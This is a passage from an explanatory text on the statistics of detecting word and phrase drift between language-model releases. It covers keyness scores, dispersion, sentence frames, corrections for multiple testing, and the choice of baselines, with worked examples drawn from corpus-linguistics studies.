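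A confidence interval shows how uncertain the size of each change is. For the word that went from 20 to 55, the usual 95% interval runs from a 1.65-fold to a 4.6-fold increase. For the common word, it runs from a 2.5% to a 6.5% increase. Both rates clearly rose, but only the first could have risen by a large amount.

### Log-odds with a prior

Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn combined the size of a difference in word rates with its uncertainty in a 2008 paper on the vocabulary of political parties. Their method adds a small amount of imaginary text to both samples before comparing them. This text contains each word at its ordinary rate, which the analyst takes from a background corpus or from the two samples combined. Statisticians call it an informative Dirichlet prior, a starting assumption about the proportions of all the words.

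If the imaginary text has $\alpha_0$ words in total and $\alpha$ occurrences of the term, the difference in log-odds is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{b+\alpha}{N_2+\alpha_0-b-\alpha} - \ln\frac{a+\alpha}{N_1+\alpha_0-a-\alpha}$$

The odds of a term are its count divided by the count of everything else, so for all but the commonest words $\delta$ is nearly the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two rates. Dividing by its approximate standard error gives the score by which analysts usually rank the terms:

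$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{a+\alpha}+\dfrac{1}{b+\alpha}}}$$

For the two words above, let the imaginary text be 100,000 words long and contain each word at its average rate in the two samples. The rarer word then gets $\alpha = 3.75$ and the common one $\alpha = 2{,}045$. For the rarer word,

$$\delta \approx \ln\frac{58.75}{23.75} = 0.906, \qquad z = \frac{0.906}{\sqrt{1/23.75+1/58.75}} \approx 3.7$$

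For the common word, $\delta$ is about 0.041 and $z$ is about 4.3. The Dirichlet score therefore ranks the two words in the same order as G², because both measure evidence against no change. Its advantage is clear for a third word that is absent from the old release and occurs five times in the new one.

| Word | Old count | New count | G² | Log ratio | Dirichlet z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 20 | 55 | 17.0 | 1.46 | 3.7 |
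| Very common | 20,000 | 20,900 | 19.8 | 0.06 | 4.3 |
| New | 0 | 5 | 6.9 | 3.32, with 0.5 for zero | 1.5 |

Log ratio ranks the new word first and the very common one last. G² and the Dirichlet score rank the very common word first and the new one last. But G² still overstates the evidence for the new word. Its score of 6.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009, while the exact p-value is 0.0625, the probability that five coin tosses all land the same way. G² handles rare words much better than the chi-squared test in the unequal samples above, but it is an approximation and is inaccurate at counts this low.

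The prior adds a quarter of an imaginary occurrence to the new word's count in each release, so the estimated increase is 5.25/0.25, or 21-fold, instead of infinite. The standard error then includes the term $1/0.25$, which is so large that the word scores only 1.5. A flat prior, which adds the same number of imaginary occurrences for every word, would overwhelm the counts of rare words and barely affect those of common ones, so the informative prior bases the number on each word's ordinary rate.

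The analyst chooses the length of the imaginary text, $\alpha_0$. With a million words instead of 100,000, the three scores become 2.8, 3.2 and 1.5, and the new word's estimated increase shrinks from 21-fold to threefold. The order of the scores stays the same here, but far fewer words could pass a fixed cutoff, so a report needs to state $\alpha_0$.

To find habits that users might notice, it makes sense to filter words by the strength of the evidence (G²) and sort them by the size of the change (log ratio). Both the uncommon word and the very common one pass a minimum G² of 15.13, and sorting by log ratio puts the uncommon one first. The bottom of the list is still worth checking, because a 4.5% rise in "in" might come from a change in grammar, such as more prepositional phrases, that wouldn't show up in the rate of any single phrase.

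### A term confined to a few outputs

All these formulas treat occurrences as independent, so one article about goblins can make it look as if the model uses the word often in general. Dispersion, which measures how evenly a term's occurrences are spread across the documents, distinguishes the two cases.

Suppose each million-word sample consists of 1,000 outputs of 1,000 words. In the old release, the 20 occurrences are spread over 19 outputs. In the new release, the 55 occurrences might be spread over 50 outputs, or 40 of them might be in a single output, with the other 15 spread over 14 more. The word counts are the same in both cases, and so are G², the log ratio and the Dirichlet score.

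Jesse Egbert and Doug Biber proposed a remedy called text dispersion keyness, which applies the G² formula to the number of documents that contain the term and ignores repetitions within a document. If 19 outputs from one version and 50 from the other contain the term, G² is 14.4, slightly below the 17.0 for word counts. If the numbers are 19 and 15, G² is 0.5, too low to suggest a difference between the versions.

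Counting outputs also discards information. If a new release used a word four times in every response that contained it, and the old release used it only once, the repetition would not change the number of outputs counted. Comparing G² for words with G² for outputs reveals such cases, since a high score for words and a low score for outputs means that a few outputs account for the difference. Reading those outputs can then show whether one odd prompt or a repetitive model is responsible.

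Stefan Gries measures dispersion separately from frequency. His deviation of proportions is

$$DP = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |v_i - s_i|$$

where $s_i$ is document $i$'s share of all the words and $v_i$ its share of the term's occurrences. A value of 0 means that the term is spread in exact proportion to the text, and a value near 1 means that it is concentrated. For rare terms the measure has little room to vary. Fifty-five occurrences can reach at most 55 of 1,000 outputs, so DP cannot be lower than 0.945. It is 0.950 when they are in 50 outputs and 0.985 when 40 are in one article.

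Gries has also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D = \sum_i v_i \log_2\frac{v_i}{s_i}$$

In the same example, it is 4.4 for the spread-out word and 8.1 for the concentrated one, a much clearer contrast than DP gives. The lowest possible value for 55 occurrences is 4.2. An analyst can compare these values between releases when the numbers of outputs are equal and the counts are similar. However, a word that becomes more common will also become better dispersed because it has more chances to appear.

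Graphite's 250-article requirement is a crude dispersion filter of the same kind. It would remove the goblin article and also the 50 outputs in the other version of the example.

### From words to sentence frames

A model can overuse a phrasing without overusing any of the individual words in it. "Less like a tool and more like a partner" and "less like a race and more like a dance" contain no unusual vocabulary, and each full phrase may occur only once. Both can be counted as instances of the frame "less like a _ and more like", where the blank stands for any word. Druck found this frame about 105 times as often in Opus 5's articles as in the human ones.

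To search for unknown frames, a program can take every sequence of, say, five to eight words, replace one or more inner words with a gap, and count the resulting patterns. A single sentence produces many overlapping patterns, so the number to test grows quickly. Analysts also have to set a maximum gap width, because a low limit misses longer variants of a construction and a high one joins words with no grammatical connection.

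In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) treats the much-discussed "not X but Y" frame as a form of epanorthosis, the classical figure in which speakers correct themselves to say something stronger. An example from the paper is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia counted three variants in texts by Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus and in human texts of the same genres. Although the study compares three sizes of one model family, the same procedure would also work for successive releases.

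Boggia cut each text into windows of a few hundred words and calculated the rate of frames per 10,000 words. The Epanorthosis Index is the models' rate divided by the human rate for the same genre. Boggia estimated p-values with a permutation test, which pools the human and model windows, relabels them at random 5,000 times, and counts how often the relabeled difference is at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't assume a particular distribution of counts, but it does assume that the windows are independent, an assumption that fails for windows from the same speech or story.

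| Genre | Human texts, per 10,000 words | Models, per 10,000 words | Index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essay | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Narrative fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The models overused the frame in speeches and underused it in informal answers, so an average over all genres would have hidden both differences. But the evidence is thin. The result for speeches rests on 17 model windows and 19 human ones, which at 300 words per window would contain about 17 frames and 8 or 9 frames, respectively. Boggia acknowledges that neither of the two lowest p-values would remain significant after correcting for tests on seven genres. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when oratory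 followed a different style.

The detector may matter more than the sample size. Boggia tested an Italian version on 206 windows that two people had annotated by hand. Of the frames it flagged, 82% were genuine self-corrections in model text but only 17% in human text, because people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrast. If those percentages also held for the English speeches, the genuine rates would be about 27 per 10,000 words for the models and 2.5 for people, a ratio of about 11 instead of 2.2. This is only an illustration, because the 82% comes from 26 windows and the annotators often disagreed about which uses were genuine.

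A detector is more likely to be equally accurate on two releases from one developer than on a model and a nineteenth-century orator. If it is equally accurate on both releases, its errors cancel in the ratio of their rates. A small annotated sample from each release would show whether the accuracy is equal.

Instructions can also change how often the frame appears. In another of Boggia's experiments, adding one line that told the models to write affirmatively cut the frame's rate in Italian speeches from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words, with the weights unchanged.

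A new model version can replace one phrasing with a similar one. Сизов reports that Opus 5.5 now avoids "it's not X, it's Y" but still tends to write "it's more than X, it's Y". Graphite found the frame "is more than a _ it" at 98 times the human rate. A detector that counts only the older wording would show an improvement, even though readers would notice much the same habit.

Parsing sentences makes it possible to count grammatical constructions even when the examples share no words. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) examines features including nouns used as verbs, stacked nouns and inanimate subjects. Compared with paraphrases, frontier models overused rare n-grams, nouns as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that", as in "the report the team wrote". The models differed notably from one another. The effects were smaller for essays,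 another sign that drift in grammar depends on the kind of text.

### Automated profiles of overused phrases

The search for favorite words and phrases is easy to automate. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model they analyzed and calculated a ratio for every word and every two- or three-word phrase:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

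Here $f_{\text{LLM}}(p)$ and $f_{\text{human}}(p)$ are the frequencies of pattern $p$ in the model's text and in human text. The log ratio is the base-2 logarithm of $f_{\text{LLM}}(p)/f_{\text{human}}(p)$. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" had a ratio of 85,513, and "heart hammered ribs" had a ratio of 1,192. The phrase looks odd because the program first removes function words such as "against" and "his".

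Ratios this large depend heavily on the denominator, which is the human rate. If people used "Elara" once in 100 million words, the model's rate would be about 855 per million. If the human corpus contained the name twice as often, the ratio would be half as large, even though the model hadn't changed. Because the ratio has no error term, the analysis relies on a dispersion rule to exclude accidental patterns. A pattern must appear in responses to at least three separate prompts, which excludes a character's name that one story repeats 50 times.

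A model's "slop fingerprint" consists of its 120 most overused words, 40 two-word phrases and 40 three-word phrases. "Slop" is the authors' term for this repetitive wording. They compared fingerprints by the average difference in the terms' ranks and found that models from the same family clustered together. However, many terms appear on most models' lists. Of 67 models, 98.5% had "flickered" on their lists, and 68.7% had "voice barely whisper", from "voice barely above a whisper". Such terms are of little help in identifying a particular release, but a change in their rate between two releases is still drift.

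Comparing the fingerprints of successive releases would be a quick first check. Ranks can mislead, though, because the list always has 120 words, so a word can drop out either because the new release uses it less or because other words overtook it. Computing the word's log ratio between releases from the original counts shows which happened.

Removing function words also deletes the distinctive word from phrases like "need not", one of the clearest differences between Sol and Astra. To catch "not X, but Y", Paech and colleagues had to write separate search patterns by hand. One looks for a negation such as "not just", then up to 100 characters and a punctuation mark, then "it", "they" or "you", with dozens of exceptions for particular following words. They found such constructions up to 6.3 times as often in model output as in human writing. Boggia's index for argumentative essays was 1.3,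 and Druck found that Astra used corrective framing, a broader group that includes "rather than", 12 times as often as people. The three figures can't be ranked against one another because the models, genres, search patterns and human texts differed. A comparison between releases is meaningful only if the genre, search patterns and human texts stay the same.

*Antislop* is designed to remove the overused phrases it finds, either by suppressing them during generation or by training the model to avoid them. After the first round of suppression, it generates new text and repeats the search to catch overused phrases that emerge once the original ones are gone. A developer who has removed a word like "goblin" could also generate text with the new release and search it for new overused phrases.

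## False alarms when a whole vocabulary is tested

A developer who searches each release for overused phrases needs to know how many the search would find if the model had not changed. Corpus linguists have measured this on human writing. They divide one collection of texts into groups at random and run the usual tests. The groups differ only by chance, so every word the tests flag is a false positive.

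### Random splits of human writing

In *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) compared six tests, including log-likelihood (G²) and Pearson's chi-squared, on British prose fiction, using the first 2,000 words of each text. They put 200 texts in each of two groups, tested the 3,302 words that occurred at least 50 times, and repeated the split 500 times.

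When nothing differs, a sound test gives p-values below 0.05 in 5% of trials, below 0.01 in 1%, and so on. For each word, the researchers checked whether its 500 p-values followed this pattern. With the log-likelihood test, 65% of the words failed, and with chi-squared, 57.6% did. The failures included some of the most frequent and evenly spread words. With three tests that compare whole texts, 3.6% to 4.8% of words failed, all of them infrequent and unevenly spread.

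These percentages are shares of words with unreliable p-values, so they don't show how many false positives an analyst would see. Bestgen counted the false positives directly in *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*. He used Michael Oakes and Malcolm Farrow's comparison of English from Australia, Britain, India, New Zealand and the United States, which had hundreds of texts from each country. To limit false positives, Oakes and Farrow had set the significance threshold at about two in a billion, so that their 509,920 tests together should have had only one chance in a thousand of producing any. They had also discarded words concentrated in too few parts of a corpus.

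Bestgen shuffled the texts among the five countries 10,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. About ten of the shuffles should have produced any false positives, but all 10,000 did, with an average of 170 flagged words, or 577 without the dispersion filter. The analysis had flagged 1,050 words in the original, unshuffled texts, so about 16% of those may have been due to chance.

### Words come in clusters

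One of the most "typically British" words in Oakes and Farrow's results was "thalidomide". All 55 occurrences were in a single text.

Chi-squared and log-likelihood tests treat each word in a corpus as an independent draw. But corpora are sampled as whole texts, and a text that uses a word once is likely to use it again. Kenneth Church stated in the title of a 2000 paper that the chance of two Noriegas (the Panamanian general) in a text is closer to $p/2$ than to $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of at least one. If one text in a thousand mentions him, about one in a million would mention him twice under independence, compared with about one in two thousand by Church's estimate.

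Clustering makes word counts vary more from sample to sample than these tests assume. For a rare word, the variance is larger by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the number of occurrences in text $i$. If no text contains the word more than once, the factor is 1. If every text that contains it has it four times, the factor is 4, and the true standard error is twice what the test assumes. A cutoff meant to flag 5% of unchanged words will then flag 33% of them. One meant to flag 1 in 10,000, such as a G² of 15.13, will flag about 5%. In a vocabulary of 20,000 such words, that means about 1,000 false positives instead of two.

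The name "Matilda" is an extreme case. In the full texts behind Lijffijt and colleagues' study, male authors use it 408 times and female authors 169 times, and the chi-squared and log-likelihood tests both give p-values below 0.0001. But the name occurs in only five of the 409 texts. All 408 uses by male authors are in one text, and the uses by female authors are split among four texts, with 155, 11, 2 and 1. The variance factor is about 330, so the pooled tests understate the standard error by a factor of about 18. Corrected for this, the difference falls from about 11.8 standard errors to 0.65, which gives a p-value of about 0.5.

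Common words also cluster in particular texts. Men in the sample used "I" 17,482 times per million words and women 16,864 times. The difference is highly significant under a chi-squared test, but a bootstrap test on whole texts gives a p-value of 0.52. A novel with a first-person narrator uses "I" constantly, so adding or removing a few such novels can shift either group's rate. The chi-squared test also flagged "back", "down", "out" and "up" as male words. Lijffijt and colleagues warn that this result could be mistaken for a discovery about men's interest in space. The bootstrap test found little evidence of a difference for any of the four words.

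To confirm the cause, the researchers repeated the random splits with individual words instead of texts, which breaks up the clusters. The log-likelihood test then gave p-values that were too low for only 3.9% of words, and the chi-squared test did so for none.

A stricter cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because words cluster to different degrees. Lijffijt et al., in *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, found that words range from tightly clustered to evenly spread, regardless of frequency. When Bestgen raised the chi-squared cutoff until the shuffled corpora gave the intended error rate, only 31 of the original words remained significant, and "color" and "center" no longer registered as significantly more common in American English.

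### Tests that compare whole texts

The remedy is to make each response the unit of analysis. The analyst divides a word's count in each response by the response's length in words, which gives one list of rates for the old release and one for the new. The analyst can then compare the lists with any of several tests.

Kilgarriff's *Comparing word frequencies across corpora* (1996) proposed a rank test as a replacement for chi-squared. The test sorts the responses from both releases by the word's rate. The lowest gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and ties share their average rank. The test then adds up the ranks for one release and calculates how often a random division of the responses would give a sum at least as extreme. A response that uses "goblin" 30 times gets the top rank, however far its rate is above the next highest. For a rare word, nearly every response ties at zero, so the test effectively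 compares how many responses from each release contain the word.

A bootstrap test simulates collecting the texts again. It draws a new set of responses at random from each list, with replacement, so some responses appear more than once and others not at all. It then compares the two releases' rates and repeats this thousands of times. If the old release has the higher rate in 1% of the rounds and the new one in 99%, the two-sided p-value is 0.02. For "Matilda", about 37% of the rounds leave out the one man's text with the name, and in those rounds the women's rate is almost always higher. Doubling that share gives about 0.73, close to the published p-value of 0.78.

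The permutation test, which Boggia used on short windows of text, can also shuffle the release labels of whole documents. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, describes it with slips of paper:

1. Write each document's length and its number of occurrences of the word on a slip.
2. Shuffle the slips and draw as many as there are documents in the first corpus.
3. Add up the occurrences and lengths on the drawn slips, do the same for the rest, and calculate the keyness score.
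4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a score at least as high as the real one.

The method works with any score, including the log ratio, and *Keyword Analysis Using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) provides it as a free R package. The method assumes that the two sets of documents are alike in type and length. If a new release writes answers twice as long, the labels are no longer interchangeable, and a small p-value may reflect length instead of vocabulary.

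Bestgen (2017), in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests*, tested whether findings from these two tests hold up in other texts. He compared a million words of British English with a million of American English, using a significance threshold of one in a million. He then checked whether each flagged word was also more frequent in the same variety of English in two much larger corpora.

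| Test | Words flagged | Same direction in the larger corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 577 | 83% |
| Log-likelihood | 805 | 81% |
| Rank test | 122 | 99% |
| Permutation test on mean rates | 104 | 99% |

Agreement in direction is a lenient standard, since it would occur by chance half the time. If the 151 log-likelihood words that failed were false alarms, about as many false alarms probably passed by chance, for a total of around 300 out of 805. The text-level tests were far more reliable but missed several hundred differences that were probably real. This was partly because the smallest possible p-value with a million shuffles is one in a million, so a word reached the threshold only if no shuffle matched the observed difference.

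When the two text-level tests disagree, Bestgen advises looking at how the word is distributed. The rank test is more sensitive to small differences across many texts, while the permutation test on means is more sensitive to a few texts with high rates. Neither works well for very rare words. Lijffijt and colleagues found that the rank test's p-values were unreliable for nearly half of the words that occurred 20 to 50 times, and that the bootstrap test did best on these words.

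### Several answers to one prompt

A model's response is much shorter than a novel, so it has less room for repetition. But testers often collect many responses to each prompt, and these also form clusters because answers to the same question share vocabulary.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, in whether they contain the word. With $k$ answers per prompt, the variance of the word's overall rate is larger than for unrelated answers by a factor of

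$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7 for ten answers to each of 100 prompts, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 270 unrelated ones. Adding prompts would help far more than collecting a hundred answers to each, which would raise that figure only to about 326.

Comparing the releases prompt by prompt removes much of this variation, but the releases may still differ on a single prompt. Suppose each release answers each of 50 prompts 20 times. The new release uses "tapestry" in 18 of its 20 answers to a question about castles, and the word appears in no other answer from either release. A test that treats the 1,000 answers per release as independent compares 18 with 0 and gives a p-value of about 0.000008. This is good evidence that the new release answers this one question differently, but almost no evidence about whether it favors the word in general.

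To test for a general habit, the analyst calculates the difference between the releases on each prompt, then randomly reverses the signs of these differences many times. The p-value is the share of trials in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the real one. In the castle example, only one prompt shows any difference, and reversing its sign doesn't change its size, so the p-value is 1. If the word had become more common by the same amount on ten prompts and less common on none, the p-value would be $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.002.

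### Correcting for many tests

Even with perfect p-values, testing a million words and phrases at the 5% level would yield about 50,000 false positives if nothing had changed. Searches of this size are realistic, since a single keyness analysis may test hundreds of thousands of candidates (Evert, *Measuring Keyness*).

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For $m$ tests and an overall error rate $\alpha$, it flags a term only if

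$$p \le \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below $\alpha$, however the tests are related. For a million terms and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the threshold for each term is 0.00000005.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient standard in 1995, the false discovery rate (FDR). This is the expected share of the reported differences that are not real. Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with its own limit:

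$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

The procedure finds the last term in the list that meets its limit, then flags that term and every term above it. It keeps the FDR at or below $\alpha$ if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed that the guarantee holds for any relationship between the tests if the analyst also divides each limit by $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/m$. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests and about 14.4 for a million.

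Here are ten terms with invented p-values and an $\alpha$ of 0.05. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for every term.

| Rank | Term | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goblin | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | rather than | 0.0042 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | quietly | 0.0090 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | if you want | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | tapestry | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
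| 6 | however | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | in short | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | gentle | 0.33 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | perhaps | 0.58 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | and | 0.91 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Without correction, the analyst would flag six terms. Bonferroni flags "goblin" and "rather than". Benjamini–Hochberg flags the top five, including "if you want", which misses its own limit but is flagged because it ranks above "tapestry", which meets its limit. Benjamini–Yekutieli, which can be stricter than Bonferroni when few terms have small p-values, flags only "goblin".

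Counting one real habit several times through overlapping n-grams can make it harder for other terms to pass Bonferroni and easier for them to pass the FDR procedures. Suppose the analyst adds five longer phrases that contain "goblin", such as "little goblin", each also with a p-value of 0.0004. There are now 15 tests but no new habit. The Bonferroni limit falls to 0.0033, so "rather than" no longer passes. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, "however" moves to rank 11, where the limit is 0.037, and it passes for the first time. Under Benjamini–Yekutieli, "rather than" moves to rank 7, where the limit is 0.0070, and also passes.

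Dependence between n-grams also affects the guarantees. Bonferroni's still holds, but the correction becomes needlessly strict. Benjamini–Hochberg's is less certain, because some n-grams rise together while others replace one another. The procedure usually still works well in practice, but false discoveries tend to cluster, with none in most comparisons and dozens in a few. Benjamini–Yekutieli's guarantee holds. Even a correct FDR can mislead a reader who counts habits rather than n-grams. A six-word stock phrase contains 21 n-grams, from single words to the whole phrase. If all 21 are flagged along with one false term, only 1 in 22 discoveries (4.5%) is false, but the reader sees two habits, one of which doesn't exist. Analysts can avoid this by merging overlapping n-grams into families before testing.

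Corrections also increase the amount of text needed. For a single word chosen in advance, detecting a rise as large as the one in "goblin" after GPT-5.1 required about 9 expected mentions in the old sample. The same formula gives the following figures for stricter thresholds.

| Search | p-value threshold | Expected mentions in old sample |
|---|---|---|
| One term chosen in advance | 0.05 | 9 |
| 20,000 terms, Bonferroni | 0.0000025 | 36 |
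| A million terms, Bonferroni | 0.00000005 | 47 |
| A million terms, Benjamini–Hochberg, if 1,000 pass | 0.00005 | 28 |
| A million terms, Benjamini–Yekutieli, if 1,000 pass | 0.0000035 | 36 |

At one mention per 10,000 responses, collecting 47 mentions requires 470,000 responses from each release. If the mentions cluster, the number of responses needed grows by about the variance factor described earlier.

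The analyst can drop the rarest terms without losing any discoveries. If a term occurs in only five responses, all from the new release, the p-value is $2/2^5$, or 0.0625, the smallest possible with five responses. Passing Bonferroni over a million terms takes at least 26 responses that contain the term, so any term found in fewer than 26 responses across both releases combined can be left out. This reduces the number of tests, and because the filter ignores which release used the term, it doesn't favor false positives.

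Permutation tests require extra computation because very small p-values need a great many shuffles. Bestgen calculated that an analyst would need 509,920,000 shuffles to verify a single result at Oakes and Farrow's threshold. Analysts can reduce the computation by running a few thousand shuffles for every term and continuing only for the most promising ones.

### Is the null hypothesis ever true?

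Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argued that significance tests are poorly suited to word counts. People choose words for a purpose, so word use always has patterns, and a null hypothesis that assumes randomness is always false. A test may fail to reject it when the corpus is small, but will reject it for almost any pair of phenomena when the corpus is large enough, so a small p-value then shows only that the corpus was large. In Kilgarriff's example, purchases of cat food and shoe polish have no obvious connection, but hot weather or Saturday shopping might affect both slightly, and data from a billion shopping trips would probably reveal the link.

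He divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus at random into two halves and calculated each word's contribution to the chi-squared statistic. The average contribution would be 0.5 if single words were drawn at random, but for the ten most common words it was 18.76, about 38 times as high. With variance inflated that much, a test at the 5% threshold would flag roughly three quarters of such words.

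The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the argument does, because it refutes only the hypothesis that the two halves are random samples of words. The halves were random samples of texts by construction, and tests based on that hypothesis behaved well for frequent words in Lijffijt and colleagues' splits. In *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, Koplenig (2019) raises the related objection that a test requires the analyst to select the sample at random but doesn't require writers to choose words at random.

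The point about sample size is harder to answer. Retraining a language model changes nearly every probability a little, so two releases almost certainly use any given word at slightly different rates. With enough responses, even a valid test would flag every common word.

Stefan Gries replied to Kilgarriff in the same journal in 2005. According to Koplenig, Gries proposed measuring effect size as well as significance, and showed that this removes many of the problems. He also noted that Kilgarriff had made only one random split and had not corrected for multiple tests. In a mailing-list post, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, Gries (2010) summarized his reply as showing that corrected p-values sometimes do "*exactly* what they're supposed to do".

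Bestgen applied the Bonferroni correction to 10,000 shuffles and found false positives every time, which counts against relying on correction alone. According to Bestgen, Gries's simulations could not have revealed the problem because they compared individual texts, not corpora of many texts. Effect sizes can also mislead. In the same mailing-list thread, another member suggested counting only differences of at least a factor of two, the rule Graphite later used for its "tells". Gries answered that effect sizes, too, may be inflated when data points depend on one another. "Matilda" would easily pass the twofold rule, with 56.7 occurrences per million words for men and 20.2 for women.

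Koplenig goes further than either of them and recommends abandoning significance tests in corpus linguistics. He argues that a corpus is never a random sample of a language, because nobody can list everything its speakers say and write to sample from it. This objection has less force for language models, because a tester can generate as many responses from a release as needed, and a company can draw prompts at random from its own traffic. The objection still applies fully to prompts that someone made up, since the results may not hold for other prompts.

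### Requiring a minimum change

A test can account for effect size by replacing the hypothesis of no change with one of no important change. The analyst might decide that a rise of less than 50% doesn't matter, then flag a word only if its whole confidence interval is above 1.5 times the old rate. Collecting more text then no longer causes the test to flag trivial differences.

Evert combines this idea with the Bonferroni correction in a single score. It takes the confidence interval for the log ratio, widens it to allow for the number of terms tested, and uses the end closer to zero. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero.

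In the earlier comparison of keyness formulas, one word rose from 20 to 55 occurrences per million words and the other from 20,000 to 20,900. Each change looked highly significant on its own, but both words score zero when 20,000 terms are tested with a million words from each release. With ten million words per release and the same rates, the interval for the rarer word starts at about 1.9 times the old rate, which gives a score of 0.9. The common word's interval starts at about 1.03 times the old rate, which gives a score of 0.04. The rarer word therefore ranks first, and requiring a minimum rise of 50% would exclude the common one. Evert recommends using document counts wherever suitable, because the calculation otherwise treats every occurrence as independent.

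### Fresh outputs and same-model comparisons

Koplenig's alternative to significance testing is replication, which is easy when a model can write more text on request. An analyst might search a million terms in one set of responses, choose the 200 most promising, and test only those in a new set. The Bonferroni threshold for those 200 tests is 0.00025. Detecting a rise as large as that in "goblin" would then take about 24 expected mentions in the new sample, instead of 47. The first sample must still be large enough for the term to reach the top 200. Using new prompts gives stronger confirmation than collecting new answers to the old ones, because it also tests whether the habit extends to other questions.

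A same-model comparison shows whether the whole procedure works as intended, which neither a correction nor a replication does. This comparison is Kaplan's null test, run on two samples from one unchanged release, and it should include every step from splitting words to final filtering. Repeating it estimates how many false positives to expect between releases. If the procedure flags an average of 170 terms within one release and 1,050 between two, about 16% of the 1,050 are probably false. Bestgen made the same calculation for national varieties of English.

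The repetitions also test the claimed error rate. If a procedure is supposed to produce at least one false positive in only 5% of comparisons, about 5 of 100 independent same-model comparisons should contain one. If the claimed rate is correct, 12 or more would do so less than 1% of the time. Reshuffling a single pool of responses 100 times requires fewer responses but is less informative, because all the shuffles share the same texts.

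The result also depends on how the tester divides the responses. In the castle example, if each sample received half of the answers to every prompt, "tapestry" would appear about nine times in each, and the test would not flag it. If all the answers to a prompt went into the same sample, that sample would contain all 18 uses, and a test that pools the answers would flag the word. Splitting each prompt's answers is right for claims about that particular panel, while keeping them together is right for claims about the model's habits in general.

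All the random-split experiments above used human writing, so their error rates may not carry over to language models. It is unclear whether anyone has published a same-model comparison for keyness scores on model outputs. Such a comparison should include samples collected on different days as well as samples collected together. Two samples from the same hour can't reveal variation from changes in serving software or system prompts, but that variation is present when releases are sampled months apart.

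## Choosing the baseline: two studies of overused words in medical abstracts

A same-model comparison measures how often a procedure raises false alarms, but testers must also choose a baseline, and that choice can determine whether they find any drift. Two studies of PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, used different baselines. One compared the abstracts of 2024 with a trend projected from earlier years. The other compared text from models after their later training with human text and with text from the same models before that training. Neither study compares successive releases, but testers can use both methods to do so.

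### A trend projected from earlier years

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for traces of ChatGPT in medical writing. They collected 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated, for each word, the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. Their main analysis covers 26,657 words that appeared in more than one abstract in 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024.

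Words become more common for many reasons, such as a new disease or a growing field. The researchers therefore estimated what each word's share would have been in 2024 if its earlier trend had continued. They left out 2023, because models could already have affected it:

$$q = p_{2022} + 2\max\{p_{2022} - p_{2021},\ 0\}$$

A word that rose from 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 to 2.1% in 2022 has an expected share of 2.3% in 2024. If a word was declining, the formula uses its 2022 share as the expected share, so the estimated excess is smaller than it would be if the formula extended the decline.

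Two measures compare the expected share $q$ with the observed share $p$:

$$\delta = p - q, \qquad r = \frac{p}{q}$$

The ratio $r$ picks out rare words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in 13.8 times as many. The difference $\delta$ picks out common ones, such as "potential" (5.2 percentage points above expectation) and "findings" (4.1 points). A word counts as excess vocabulary if $\delta$ is above 0.01 or if

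$$\log_{10} r > \frac{\log_{10} 2}{4}\,\left|\log_{10} p\right|$$

The required ratio is 2 for a word that appears in one abstract in 10,000, about 1.7 for one in 1,000, and 1.4 for one in 100. The researchers set these thresholds without using a significance test, choosing them so that most words in the years before Covid fell well below them.

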